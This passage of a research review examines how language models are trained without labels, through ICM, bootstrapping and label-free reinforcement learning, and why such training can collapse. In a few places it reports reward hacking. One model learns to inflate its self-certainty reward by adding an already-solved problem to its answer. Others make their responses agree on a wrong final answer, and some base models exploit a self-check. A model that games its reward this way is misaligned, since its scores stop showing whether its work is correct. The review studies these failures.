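The minimax version fails because keeping the new model close to the original by every measure does not necessarily bring it closer to the ideal. Mohri and colleagues do prove that averaging the answers to equivalent inputs improves a model under a whole family of divergences at once, provided that the divergences satisfy a strong convexity condition and the average is one of the available models. They conclude that universal improvement is possible only in restrictive circumstances.

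#### The two-step method

The two-step method first finds the closest coherent set of scores, without requiring them to add up to one, and then finds the allowed model closest to those scores. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the first step takes the geometric mean of the probabilities across wordings. In the example with 0.8 and 0.4, if there are only two possible answers, this gives 0.57 for the correct answer and 0.35 for the other. If any pair of probabilities is allowed, the second step rescales these to 0.62 and 0.38.

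Mohri and colleagues prove that the two-step and direct methods give the same model for squared distance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence and most other common choices, so the two-step method has the same guarantee of improvement. They also use the two-step method to show that the resulting model is the best coherent model against the worst-case ideal.

Projection is like a vote among different wordings, except that it changes the model itself. Ordinary majority voting combines the model's answers each time someone asks a question, but leaves the model inconsistent. Qiu and colleagues describe their theory as generalising consistency methods from agreement between slightly altered inputs to predictability across different questions.

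### Applying the view to language models

In the main ICM experiments, zero-shot answers were too inaccurate for these guarantees to apply. They were about 60% accurate on TruthfulQA, so at least 40% of the labels in one of the two classes were wrong, above the limit of one third in Wei and colleagues' theorem. The theorem's guarantee is also weak just below that limit, because c in the bound cannot exceed one divided by the highest error rate in any class. If 30% of the labels in each class are wrong, the best the theorem can guarantee is an error rate of about 26%, while ICM's final model had an error rate of about 9%.

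On GSM8K verification, zero-shot accuracy was 48%, so more than half of the labels were wrong. Guarantees for simpler models also depend on the initial model being good enough. The survey *Self-Training* (2022) describes a guarantee for linear classifiers that learn first from a few true labels and then from their own predictions. This guarantee requires the initial classifier to satisfy certain conditions.

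The original ICM algorithm starts from random labels instead of zero-shot answers, but these are no better. Eight random true-or-false labels have a 36% chance of being mostly right, the same chance of being mostly wrong, and a 27% chance of an even split. If later labels simply followed the majority, the search would reverse the correct labels as often as it found them, so error cancellation alone cannot guide the search towards the correct labels.

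Error cancellation may matter more after the search, when most of the labels are already correct. Alizadeh and colleagues found that a model finetuned on ICM's labels was slightly more accurate than the labels themselves, which is consistent with the model correcting some of the mistakes. How much it can correct should depend on whether ICM's mistakes are as scattered as random mistakes in an equally accurate set of labels.

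Systematic mistakes are a more basic problem. Suppose a model repeats a popular misconception however someone words it. If neighbours are paraphrases, the mislabelled claims have no correctly labelled neighbours, so expansion fails. Projection changes nothing because the model is already consistent, and training with a majority vote as the reward would reinforce the mistake. This matters particularly for TruthfulQA.

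A broader definition of neighbours could avoid this problem. Lang and colleagues' theorems allow any definition, including closeness in a model's internal representation. If a model represents true claims about unrelated subjects in a similar way, correct labels on some subjects could outweigh a misconception about another. But the explanation then works only if the model already distinguishes true claims from false ones, which makes it similar to the third view.

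Self-training also lacks one advantage of weak-to-strong training. A weaker model's mistakes may be hard for GPT-4 to copy because GPT-4 represents the inputs differently. When a base model is finetuned on its own zero-shot answers, the mistakes should be easier to copy because training starts from the same weights that produced them.

The experiments on expansion used generated images and a simple classifier of film reviews, so they don't show whether expansion holds for a language model trained on its own labels. A researcher could adapt Lang and colleagues' procedure to TruthfulQA by paraphrasing each claim that a base model mislabels and checking whether the model labels the paraphrase correctly. If it rarely does, scattered errors are unlikely to explain ICM's success on that benchmark, at least when paraphrases are used as neighbours.

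## Is the search for coherent labels needed?

The four views differ on how much ICM's search contributes. In the compression view, the search matters because it finds labels that fit together across many questions. If labels only identify the task, or if scattered mistakes cancel out, a procedure that takes much less compute should do nearly as well.

Two sets of experiments address this question. Wen and colleagues altered parts of ICM to see what changed. In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues posted *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, in which they tried to match ICM without its search. Fabien Roger worked on both papers, and Tianyi Qiu, first author on the compression paper, worked on the second.

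### Altering parts of ICM

Wen and colleagues tested whether any labels as accurate as ICM's would work as well, since Llama models might perform well on these benchmarks despite some wrong labels. They made a second set of labels with the same accuracy as ICM's but with random mistakes, and used each set as worked examples in a long prompt. ICM's labels always gave substantially better results.

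Mahbub and colleagues ran a similar test on group opinions. They randomly changed ICM's labels to produce a less coherent set whose accuracy was within half a percentage point of the original. ICM's labels did better in 23 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset. With Llama 3.1 70B, ICM's labels scored 71.7% on national opinion and the altered labels scored 67.0%. Mahbub and colleagues describe this difference as roughly eight points and conclude that the altered labels carried almost no usable signal. But the difference is 4.7 points, and the altered labels still beat zero-shot prompting by about three points.

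Coherence could matter at equal accuracy because accuracy doesn't depend on which items have the wrong labels. Suppose a model judges 80 of 100 claims correctly with 99% confidence and assigns a 50% probability to each of the other 20 being true. Ten of the labels are wrong. If all ten mistakes are on the hard claims, the labels take about 21 bits to encode using the model's probabilities. If the mistakes are spread evenly, about eight fall on easy claims, and the labels take about 74 bits. Given the model's judgments, the second set is much stronger evidence that the label "True" means something other than true.

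ICM's mistakes probably fall mostly on claims that the model finds hard or misjudges, because the search gives each item the label the model considers more probable. This explanation fits both the compression view and the view that labels identify the task. It is a problem for error cancellation, because random mistakes are the most scattered and should be the easiest to correct. However, both experiments used prompting, while error cancellation is mainly a theory about training.

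ICM is also robust to bad initial labels. On TruthfulQA with the 8B model, Wen and colleagues started the search from labels that were random, all correct or all wrong. Random labels led to about the same average accuracy as correct ones, with slightly more variation. Wrong labels reduced accuracy only moderately, because the search could revisit and change them. Something in the model or the wording of the prompt must therefore have favoured the correct labels.

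Removing the rule against contradictions made the results only moderately worse on TruthfulQA, but on Alpaca the search almost always ended with the same label on every item. Wen and colleagues report that removing the rule often leaves the best achievable accuracy unchanged but makes the results less reliable, and they regard mutual predictability as the most important part of the score. But they never removed mutual predictability while keeping the rule, so their tests don't show how well the rule would work without it.

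### Matching ICM with simpler methods

Shrivastava and colleagues filled this gap with methods that don't calculate mutual predictability. They used the same four datasets, with Llama 3.1 8B for GSM8K verification and Llama 3.1 70B for the other three.

Their simplest method puts a few items in the prompt and labels half of them True and half False at random. They also tried bootstrapping, in these steps:

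1. Label a random part of the training set zero-shot.
2. Put eight of these guesses in the prompt, four of each label, and label another part of the training set.
3. Use the new predictions as examples in a longer prompt.

The last prompt had 128 examples when the researchers tested prompting alone, and 32 when they were making labels for finetuning.

They also enforced consistency in a separate step. For each GSM8K question, this step finds the solution that the model rates most likely to be correct. If the model rates it more likely correct than incorrect, the step labels it and every solution with the same final answer True. It labels all other solutions False. For each pair of Alpaca responses, the step takes the two opposite statements about which response is better and labels the one the model rates more probable True.

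Comparing statements in this way can remove a bias towards one label. Suppose a model gives "A is better than B" a 70% chance of being true and "B is better than A" a 60% chance. If it labels them separately, it labels both True and must be wrong about one. If it compares them, it chooses A. A model can therefore score 50% on separate statements even if it usually recognises the better response. The near-chance zero-shot scores in the original experiments may therefore understate how well the models could tell which response was better.

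For finetuning, the researchers labelled 512 items, trained the model on them, used the updated model to label the next 512, and repeated this for three passes through the training set. The table shows the results for each dataset. "Golden examples" means prompting with correct labels.

| Dataset | Random labels in the prompt | Bootstrapping, tested by prompting | Finetuning on consistent zero-shot guesses |
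|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Within 1 point of golden examples | Little further gain | Almost matches golden labels |
| GSM8K verification | Levels off near 61%, against 68% for golden examples | Needs two rounds for most of its gain | Almost matches golden labels |
| TruthfulQA | About 13 points above zero-shot | Closer to golden examples with each round | Falls short |
| Author gender | Worse than zero-shot | Matches golden examples after one round | Not tested |

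Across the datasets, random labels in the prompt recovered 53–93% of the gap between zero-shot prompting and golden examples. Finetuning on predictions made with such prompts recovered 62–96% of the gap between the untrained model and golden finetuning. Bootstrapping with enforced consistency did best, recovering 83–100% of the gap with prompting and 91–99% with finetuning.

Random labels do not always help. They worsened predictions of author gender, and in the experiments by Mahbub and colleagues they gave 61.4% on national opinion, compared with 63.9% zero-shot. Those experiments used chat models for the final predictions. A chat model may already answer in the required format, so random examples would help it less.

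ICM may also benefit from labelling easy items first. Shrivastava and colleagues tested this by keeping only the 64 most confident True predictions and 64 most confident False predictions from each group of 512. This helped on TruthfulQA after one round, but after two rounds it did little better than ordinary bootstrapping. Starting from random labels instead of zero-shot guesses made little difference. Further rounds or longer prompts improved prompting by at most one or two points and did not improve finetuning.

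Finetuning on consistent zero-shot guesses seems to show that comparing questions is unnecessary on Alpaca and GSM8K. Each label depends only on the current model and the candidate answers to the same question. But the current model has trained on its earlier labels, so those labels affect later ones through the weights. Labelling the whole set once and then training on it gave significantly worse results, so repeating the cycle of labelling and training accounts for part of the near-match.

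Shrivastava and colleagues also tried a version of mutual predictability that uses linear probes instead of prompts. It searches for labels that let a probe fitted to some of them predict the others well. On a few datasets it did about as well as contrast-consistent search, and often nearly as well as a probe trained on correct labels. Here too, a simpler method was enough, although the comparison was small and bugs affected some of its other results.

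Bootstrapping can increase mutual predictability without calculating it, because the model chooses each label after seeing others. The experiments therefore show that ICM's compute-intensive search is largely unnecessary on these benchmarks, but they don't show that coherence between labels is unnecessary. In a comment on the original announcement by Wen and colleagues, the mentor of the follow-up project wrote that the results had left them "more skeptical that mutual predictability is load-bearing". Another commenter, who had been replicating ICM, thought that consistency and the named concepts in the prompts, such as truthfulness, mattered more.

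### Larger training sets

GSM8K and Alpaca have more than ten times as many training items as the original experiments used. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training sets to about 30,000 items, finetuning on golden labels improved by about 10 points. (Alpaca's golden training labels are presumably single human judgments.) The label-free methods gained less. Most did not improve at all, and some fell to about 50–55% accuracy within one or two passes through the data.

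Fixing the labels before training prevented this collapse, but the larger sets still gave no improvement over the smaller ones. This was true for fixed labels from random prompts and from bootstrapping, both with enforced consistency.

ICM might do better, but nobody in this study ran it on the full sets. If it also stalled, the original match would look much less impressive. On GSM8K verification, for example, if golden finetuning rose from 78% to 88% while ICM stayed at 77%, ICM would recover about 72% of the gap instead of 96%.

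Wen and colleagues think a label-free method's advantage over a small set of human labels would probably grow, because the method can use unlimited unlabelled data. The new results cast doubt on this for the simple methods. A model trained on its own labels may keep relearning what it already knows, while correct labels can continue to fix its mistakes.

### Attempts to rerun ICM

Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce ICM's results using the official code. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 items in the batch. On author gender, accuracy reached about 65%, then drifted down to about 60%. They report that other researchers had similar problems.

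Wen and colleagues confirmed that the settings were the same as in the published experiments, so the difference remains unexplained. With 256 items, 46% is close to chance, so the Alpaca labels had become either muddled or nearly uniform. If previously good labels had been reversed, the figure would have been much lower.

The original paper's checks for leaked labels make it unlikely that the researchers accidentally trained on the answers, but they don't show that the published code reliably reproduces the published results on Llama.

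Smaller replications add little evidence. In *Replication of Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM)*, the GitHub user mychiffonn got 56–60% accuracy in four runs on 100 TruthfulQA items. That version left out the step that repairs contradictions and used different models, so its low accuracy could have several causes. By contrast, Mahbub and colleagues obtained labels that were 72–90% accurate on the two sets of survey questions. They repeated each search from several random starting points and kept the labels with the highest score, which may have excluded runs that went wrong.

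ICM is also difficult to replicate because it requires so much computation. To decide whether to accept one label, the algorithm recalculates the probability of every label in the set, so the number of calculations grows with the square of the number of items. A single pass over 256 items takes about 33,000 calculations, and a pass over 2,560 items takes about 3.3 million. Splitting the larger set into ten batches would reduce this to about 330,000, but the labels in one batch could not influence those in another.

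Running ICM with Llama 3.1 70B on 256 items took Shrivastava and colleagues hours on four H200s, which are among Nvidia's more powerful AI chips. Bootstrapping with 128 examples took about 40 minutes to label 1,000 items from the same dataset, and with up to 32 examples it took a few minutes.

They also found that the original prompts ended with an unnecessary space. Llama usually treats a space as part of the word that follows it, so a prompt that already ends in a space is unusual and tends to make the model continue with a number. For example, after "The capital of France is" the model wrote "Paris", but with a space added at the end, it gave a distance from Spain. Removing the space improved zero-shot accuracy slightly and random few-shot accuracy by more.

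The published scores for ICM come from the old prompts, so comparing them directly with the new methods' scores could be unfair to ICM. But the old prompts may also have made ICM's improvement over zero-shot prompting look larger. On author gender, the original accuracy was about 65% zero-shot and 80% with many golden examples, while Shrivastava and colleagues got about 75% and 78%. This reduced the gap that a label-free method could close from 15 points to three. They are not sure why the results changed, and think the prompt format may be only part of the reason.

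### Hidden supervision

A method can train without labels and still depend on information from someone who knows the answers. The clearest case is the consistency rule for TruthfulQA, which has several answers to each question, some true and some false. Wen and colleagues describe the rule as "two different answers cannot both be true". But according to Shrivastava and colleagues, the rule in use required two answers to the same question to have the same label if their correct labels were the same, and opposite labels if their correct labels differed.

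This rule leaks information about the correct labels. If a question has three true answers and four false ones, there are 128 ways to label the seven, but the rule allows only two. A model that recognises one obvious falsehood can then label all seven correctly. For example, one question asks for the largest European city that isn't the seat of a national government, and its false answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. Under the rule, anyone who knows that London is a capital can reject all four. The four claims also contradict one another, so labelling them all True may get a lower mutual predictability score for that reason alone.

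Wen and colleagues copied the data into a file without labels, but this would not remove the leak if the file still showed which answers belonged together. The size of the leak's effect is uncertain. Removing the consistency rule made ICM only moderately worse on TruthfulQA, which suggests that the leak does not explain most of its improvement. Finetuning on consistent zero-shot guesses also fell short on TruthfulQA, even though it used the same rule. But even a moderate effect could make ICM match supervised finetuning when it would otherwise fall clearly short.

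A comparison in the original paper is consistent with a leak. Wen and colleagues also finetuned Llama on labels from GPT-4o, chosen by majority vote over ten answers per item. ICM's labels led to higher accuracy on all four tasks, by 1.9 to 2.8 points on three and by 9 points on TruthfulQA. If the GPT-4o labels were made without the consistency rule, the leak could account for some of that difference. Llama might also learn better from its own labels.

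The rules for GSM8K and Alpaca are more defensible because anyone can see, without knowing the correct answers, that two solutions end in different numbers or that two statements rank the same responses in opposite orders. The author-gender rule is less clearly defensible because each pair contains one post by a man and one by a woman, so whoever made the pairs had to know the authors' genders already.

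Balancing the labels also helps. In bootstrapping, the researchers choose equal numbers of True and False predictions for the prompt, which is most appropriate when about half of the items are true. *Unsupervised Model Improvement via Internal Coherence Maximization* (2025), a community article on ICM, points out that a training set made only from GSM8K's reference solutions would contain no wrong answers, so its implementation generates eight varied solutions to each question. For a real task, nobody may know whether the unlabelled items include enough correct and incorrect examples.

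*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* includes a test without a balanced set, in which models had to tell safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. The researchers measured the chance that a method gave a random safe sequence a higher score than a random malicious one, so guessing would give 0.5. When 99% or all of the training sequences were safe, no label-free method got above 0.75. With the 70B model, a probe trained on labelled examples of a much easier task reached 0.87.

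Imbalance did not always hurt performance. On GSM8K, contrast-consistent search did at least as well when every training solution was wrong as when half were right, but it did significantly worse when every solution was right. These tests included bootstrapping but not ICM or any form of finetuning.

Choosing when to stop can also bring in outside information. In the failed Alpaca run, someone with the answer key could have stopped at 75% and reported a success. Without the key, there was no obvious sign that the later labels were worse. Qiu and colleagues recommend early stopping as one way to keep a search from becoming too coherent and losing accuracy, but it has the same problem. Keeping the highest-scoring of several runs, as Mahbub and colleagues did, avoids this problem only if the score rises and falls with accuracy.

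### How the views fare

The compression view correctly predicts that coherent labels work better than equally accurate but less coherent ones. The success of bootstrapping is consistent with the view, since Qiu and colleagues describe bootstrapping as approximate coherence optimisation. The repeated cycle of labelling and finetuning is even closer to the finetuning version of their definition. But if greater coherence meant greater accuracy, a longer search should have helped more than it did. The Alpaca collapse would be strong evidence against the view if ICM's score kept rising while accuracy fell, but Shrivastava and colleagues report only the accuracy.

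The consistency step is the finding most relevant to the sharpening view. It compares several candidate answers and picks the one the model rates highest, much like best-of-N sampling, whereas sharpening cannot change a model's answer to a single yes-or-no question. Finetuning on the step's choices worked well for mathematics but fell short on TruthfulQA, which fits the earlier finding that models often gain from checking calculations but rarely from checking facts. The Alpaca result also fits if recognising the better response is easier than writing one. Three datasets are too few to establish the pattern, and accuracy dropped when the labels were fixed in advance, which shows that picking the best candidate was not enough.

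The Alpaca results strongly support the view that labels only identify the task, because random labels nearly matched correct ones. The 10-point gain from larger golden sets also fits, and Shrivastava and colleagues interpret it the same way. The author gender results are harder to explain, because random examples made the model less accurate when they should at least have shown it the format. This is consistent with the view if random labels led the model to the wrong task, but we would still need to explain how one round of the model's own guesses corrected that.

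The results of finetuning on consistent zero-shot guesses give some support to error cancellation. Zero-shot labels were too inaccurate for the theory's guarantees, but enforcing consistency may raise their accuracy enough for a student to correct many of the remaining mistakes. The results with random mistakes are evidence against error cancellation, because those labels should have been easier to learn from than ICM's. Repeating that comparison with finetuning instead of prompting would be a fairer test. If the model trained on random mistakes did better than the one trained on ICM's labels, error cancellation would be a plausible explanation for part of the match.

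## Does training without labels keep improving a model?

The simple label-free finetuning methods stopped improving on larger training sets, and some of them collapsed. Reinforcement learning allows a longer test, because a run can last for hundreds or thousands of updates and the model keeps producing new responses to learn from. Accuracy should keep rising if the model's own training signals add ability, and level off if they only concentrate ability it already has.

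### How a model rewards itself

Most of these experiments use GRPO. The model samples a group of responses to each question, and each gets a reward. Training makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. The usual reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Label-free versions use the same algorithm with a different reward.

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, in which the model trains on the test questions themselves, without their answers. The method uses the most common final answer in the group of responses as the label, and each response that matches it gets a reward of 1.

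Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, reward the model's confidence. Their measure, self-certainty, compares the model's next-token probabilities p with a uniform distribution U, which gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability:

self-certainty = average of KL(U‖p) over the tokens of the response

Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reward low entropy in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*. They calculate the entropy, −Σ p log p, at each token and use the negative of the total over all tokens as the reward. In a second version, they reward the log probability of the whole response, as in the sharpening theorems.

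Suppose a model samples four responses to a question whose correct answer is 12. To keep the arithmetic short, the vocabulary has only four tokens, the responses are equally long, and the token probabilities within each response are the same at every step. The numbers are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

| Final answer | Token probabilities | Correct-answer reward | Majority reward | Self-certainty | Entropy per token |
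|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0 | 1 | 2.08 | 0.17 |
| 15 | 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.94 |
| 12 | 0.4995, 0.4995, 0.0005, 0.0005 | 1 | 0 | 2.76 | 0.70 |
| 9 | 0.40, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 1.33 |

Majority voting reinforces both responses that end in 15, and the entropy reward is highest for the first of them. Self-certainty depends heavily on how firmly the model rules out unlikely tokens, even when it is undecided between two likely ones. It is highest for the correct response, but not because the arithmetic is right. The last three columns would be the same if the correct answer were 15 or 9.

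### Scores beside training on correct answers

Zhao and colleagues trained several models on MATH's 7,500 training problems and compared the rewards. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Test | Before training | Self-certainty | Majority vote | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Competition mathematics | 54.4 | 61.2 | 63.6 | 63.6 |
| | GSM8K | 67.3 | 79.2 | 82.0 | 82.6 |
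| Qwen2.5-7B | Competition mathematics | 63.6 | 75.0 | – | 75.0 |
| | GSM8K | 55.3 | 87.3 | – | 82.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, chat | Competition mathematics | 43.6 | 47.6 | 47.2 | 49.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B, finetuned | Competition mathematics | 30.2 | 37.2 | – | 37.4 |

In most rows, training with label-free rewards worked nearly as well as training with correct answers. The training did not cover code generation, but self-certainty also raised Qwen2.5-3B's score on a code generation test from 9.3% to 15.3%, while training with correct answers lowered it to 8.5%.

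Zuo and colleagues report larger gains, but they trained on the test questions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500 and from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a harder mathematics competition, but fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on graduate-level science. The chat version of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500. For comparison, they also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the correct answers to MATH-500, and its accuracy stayed close to that of the model trained without labels.

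Agarwal and colleagues report that training 7-billion-parameter models for low entropy worked about as well as training them on 60,000 labelled examples on most mathematics and coding tasks. It helped Llama 3.1 8B less, and it didn't help on a task about individual people's values, where confidence is a poor guide to the right answer. They also used a validation set to decide when to stop each run, so the method was not entirely label-free if that set included correct answers.

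Some of the improvement is in how the models present their answers. Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered chat prompts with repetitive nonsense and scored 0.2% on GSM8K. After training on self-certainty, it scored 71.1%. Zuo and colleagues' results by difficulty also suggest this. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved only 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems, a lower share than at the three middle levels, and its responses to them were its longest, averaging 2,339 tokens. After training, it solved 71.2% of them and averaged 624 tokens. The untrained model had probably been rambling until it reached the 3,072-token limit.

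These gains can come very early. Trained with self-certainty, Qwen2.5-3B scored 61.8% on competition mathematics after 10 updates and 61.2% at the end, after about 60. Trained with correct answers, it scored 59.6% after 10 updates and 63.6% at the end. The 1.5B model, which started from a much lower score, kept improving after the first 10 updates.

### Random and wrong rewards

A reward can improve a model even when it contains no information about the correct answers, which suggests that label-free rewards need not work by pointing towards them. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewards based on correct answers. In the first version of the paper, they also report gains of 13.8 points from rewarding only the format of the answer and 24.1 points from using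 incorrect answers as labels.

*Spurious Rewards* attributes this to a bias in GRPO, which limits how far one batch of responses can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20%, training stops raising a token with a probability of 0.02 once it reaches 0.024. A token with a probability of 0.9 would have to reach 1.08, which is impossible, so the limit never stops it from rising. Random rewards push each token up as often as down, but the limit blocks some of the upward pushes on rare tokens and none on common ones, so on balance, behaviour that was already likely becomes more likely.

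This model often writes code as part of its reasoning, and its responses with code tend to be more accurate. According to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a commentary on the paper, the share of responses with code rose from about 65% to over 90% with spurious rewards.

Random rewards rarely help other models. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, says that Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. Zhao and colleagues found that random rewards made Qwen2.5-3B much worse. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) compares checkpoints from different stages of training. Early checkpoints barely improved with either random or correct rewards, while later ones improved with correct rewards. Some runs with random rewards reached high accuracy, but only with checkpoints from mid-training, a stage after the main pretraining.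 Random rewards therefore seem to bring out skills that a model has already learned.

Another explanation is that Qwen had memorised the test. *Checking the Checkers* found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, while Llama 3.1 8B could reconstruct 3.8%. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The gains from random rewards also largely vanished on AIME 2025, which is newer than the model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that spurious rewards switch Qwen from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. Other researchers argue that the bias in GRPO is too small to matter and that the gains depend on the model's strength, because they found gains outside the Qwen family too. The dispute is unresolved because the experiments differ in their prompts, limits and models.

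Contamination is unlikely to explain all the label-free gains. OLMo 2's training data are public, which makes hidden contamination less likely, and training for self-certainty improved that model almost as much as training on correct answers did. *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* pretrains a 7-billion-parameter model on strictly decontaminated data and still reports substantial gains from about ten updates on a single unlabelled example.

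Weak baselines can also inflate the gains. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the same model with worked examples in its prompt. In Karan and Du's experiments, lowering the sampling temperature without any training improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 almost as much as training with random rewards did. The two setups differ, so the gains may have different causes, but the result shows how much the starting score depends on the settings.

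### When accuracy peaks and falls

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest comparison. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, rewarding the model for matching its own majority answer worked as well as or better than rewarding it for correct answers, as measured on three competition tests. Accuracy then fell while the majority reward kept rising. They tuned four training settings across five label-free rewards, and performance eventually declined with nearly every combination. With the most stable settings they could find, training collapsed after around 1,000 updates, or four passes through the data.

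Other models failed sooner. With majority voting, the rewards for Llama 3.1 8B had become almost entirely wrong by update 40, and those for Qwen2.5-1.5B by update 200. Further finetuned versions of both models lasted longer. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B stayed stable with majority voting, and even that model collapsed after about 200 updates with self-certainty.

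How a model fails depends on the reward. A model rewarded for the probability of its whole response writes answers that are too short, a bias also seen in best-of-N sampling with GPT-3.5. A model rewarded for low average entropy can repeat itself, because repeated text is easy to predict. Performance declines more slowly with majority voting. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that the reasoning stays largely intact, but the model consistently puts a wrong answer in the final box, which makes its responses agree.

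Accuracy also declines slowly when self-certainty is the reward. Zhao and colleagues saw no exploitation when they updated the scorer along with the model. When they used a fixed copy of the original model as the scorer, the trained model learned within about 100 updates to raise its score by adding a problem it had already solved to its answer. But updating the scorer doesn't prevent the decline in longer runs. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) reports that self-certainty can keep rising while accuracy falls. In one example, self-certainty rose from 93.74 at the best checkpoint to 101.60 at the last one, where the answer was wrong.

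### Why agreement can rise while accuracy falls

A model earns the full majority reward when all its responses to a question end in the same answer, whatever that answer is. In He and colleagues' analysis, if the majority answer has probability p, one complete update changes it to

p′ = p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β is the weight of a penalty for moving away from the current model. With β = 1, an answer that starts at 40% rises to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. A wrong answer rises just as fast as a correct one. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains a similar proof.

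He et al. conclude that the probability of the majority answer converges to 1 if that answer never changes and its share rises at every update. These conditions don't guarantee this, because a share can keep rising and still level off below 1. The result does hold for complete updates.

This is sharpening applied to final answers, and several of the results match what we would expect from sharpening. Training should help most where the model's most common answer is usually right. In tests by Zuo et al., the gain was 45 points on the easiest MATH-500 problems and 17 on the hardest. Training on a single problem should also rarely change the model's preferred answer to it. When He et al. trained on 25 problems, one at a time, the preferred answer switched between right and wrong for only three.

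Training on one question also affects the responses to others, which can change the majority answers. If training sharpened each question separately, accuracy would approach that of the initial majority vote and stay there. Instead, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B finished more than 20 points above its initial majority vote on AMC, another mathematics competition, and longer runs on other datasets ended in collapse. The majority answers must have changed in both cases. The effect across questions can help early on, when a model learns to finish its answers, but later it can spread any habit that makes responses agree.

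The effect of dataset size supports this explanation. When He and colleagues ran 600 updates on sets of different sizes, accuracy stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. They suggest that the model memorises an answer to each problem in a small set and leaves its general behaviour mostly unchanged. Training on 32 problems whose majority answers were almost all wrong still improved scores on AIME 2024 and AMC, so correct labels cannot have caused the improvement, as with random rewards.

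Zuo and colleagues have another explanation for why wrong majorities do so little harm. On AIME 2024, only 37% of the initial majority labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were, because a response with a wrong answer correctly gets a 0 even when the label is a different wrong answer. However, the 92% makes the rewards look more informative than they are. The model was right only about 13% of the time, so giving every response a 0 would have been about 87% accurate. And whenever the majority is wrong, every response that gets a 1 is wrong.

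### Predicting and delaying the collapse

He and colleagues propose measuring a model's suitability for reinforcement learning by its time to collapse, which they define as the update at which fewer than 1% of the rewards are accurate. With settings chosen to speed up the collapse, seven models took between 14 and 195 updates to collapse, and those that took longer tended to gain more from training on correct answers. The measure requires correct answers because it compares the label-free rewards with the true ones, although He and colleagues say that none are needed.

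*No Free Lunch* (2025) instead links success to the entropy of the model's initial responses and attributes the later decline to overconfidence. He et al. doubt that entropy alone can predict the outcome. In the two model families they compared, base models started with higher entropy than their finetuned versions but collapsed sooner.

The simplest remedy is to train on a small set. Test-time training on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 avoided collapse and also improved scores on AIME 2024. Other remedies make the majority harder to fool:

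- *Co-rewarding* uses rephrased questions, so that the model has to agree with itself across different wordings.
- *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer only when the consensus is strong, and also uses negative labels to rule out unlikely answers.
- *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks answers with outside tools, which can stop a popular wrong answer from gaining votes in each round.

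Of these, only outside tools can correct a mistake that the model makes however the prompt is worded, and they add information the model didn't have.

He and colleagues had more success when the model checked its own work on Countdown, a task that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. Checking a solution takes only simple arithmetic. At around update 200, the base models began to exploit the check and the accuracy of the rewards dropped, but it then recovered. The chat version of Qwen3-1.7B improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. As with the earlier results on checking, this may not carry over to factual questions.

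### What new ability would look like

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) tests for new ability with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 20% of attempts and problem B in 2%, while the trained model solves A in 90% and never solves B. With one attempt per problem, the trained model averages 45% and the base model 11%. With 256 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves both, and the trained model solves only A.

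The paper reports this pattern for reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The base models already had the reasoning found in the trained models, and training reduced the range of problems they could solve. If even training with correct answers mostly concentrates existing ability, a label-free method can match it without adding new ability.

Guessing is also more likely to succeed when a model gets many attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the correct one about 23% of the time. Unless someone checks the reasoning, some of the base models' apparent ability may be luck.

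Later work shows that training can expand the range of problems a model can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports higher pass@256 scores for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models. The method first finds problems near or beyond the limit of what the model can solve, then adds guidance from a teacher. The new reasoning therefore comes from the teacher, and the result doesn't show that a reward generated by the model itself could produce it.

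Even a large gain in pass@256 could come from sharpening. Suppose a solution has 20 steps and the base model gets each one right with probability 0.6. It produces a correct solution about once in 27,000 attempts, so 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If training raises each probability to 0.95, the model solves the problem in about 36% of attempts, although the base model could already do every step.

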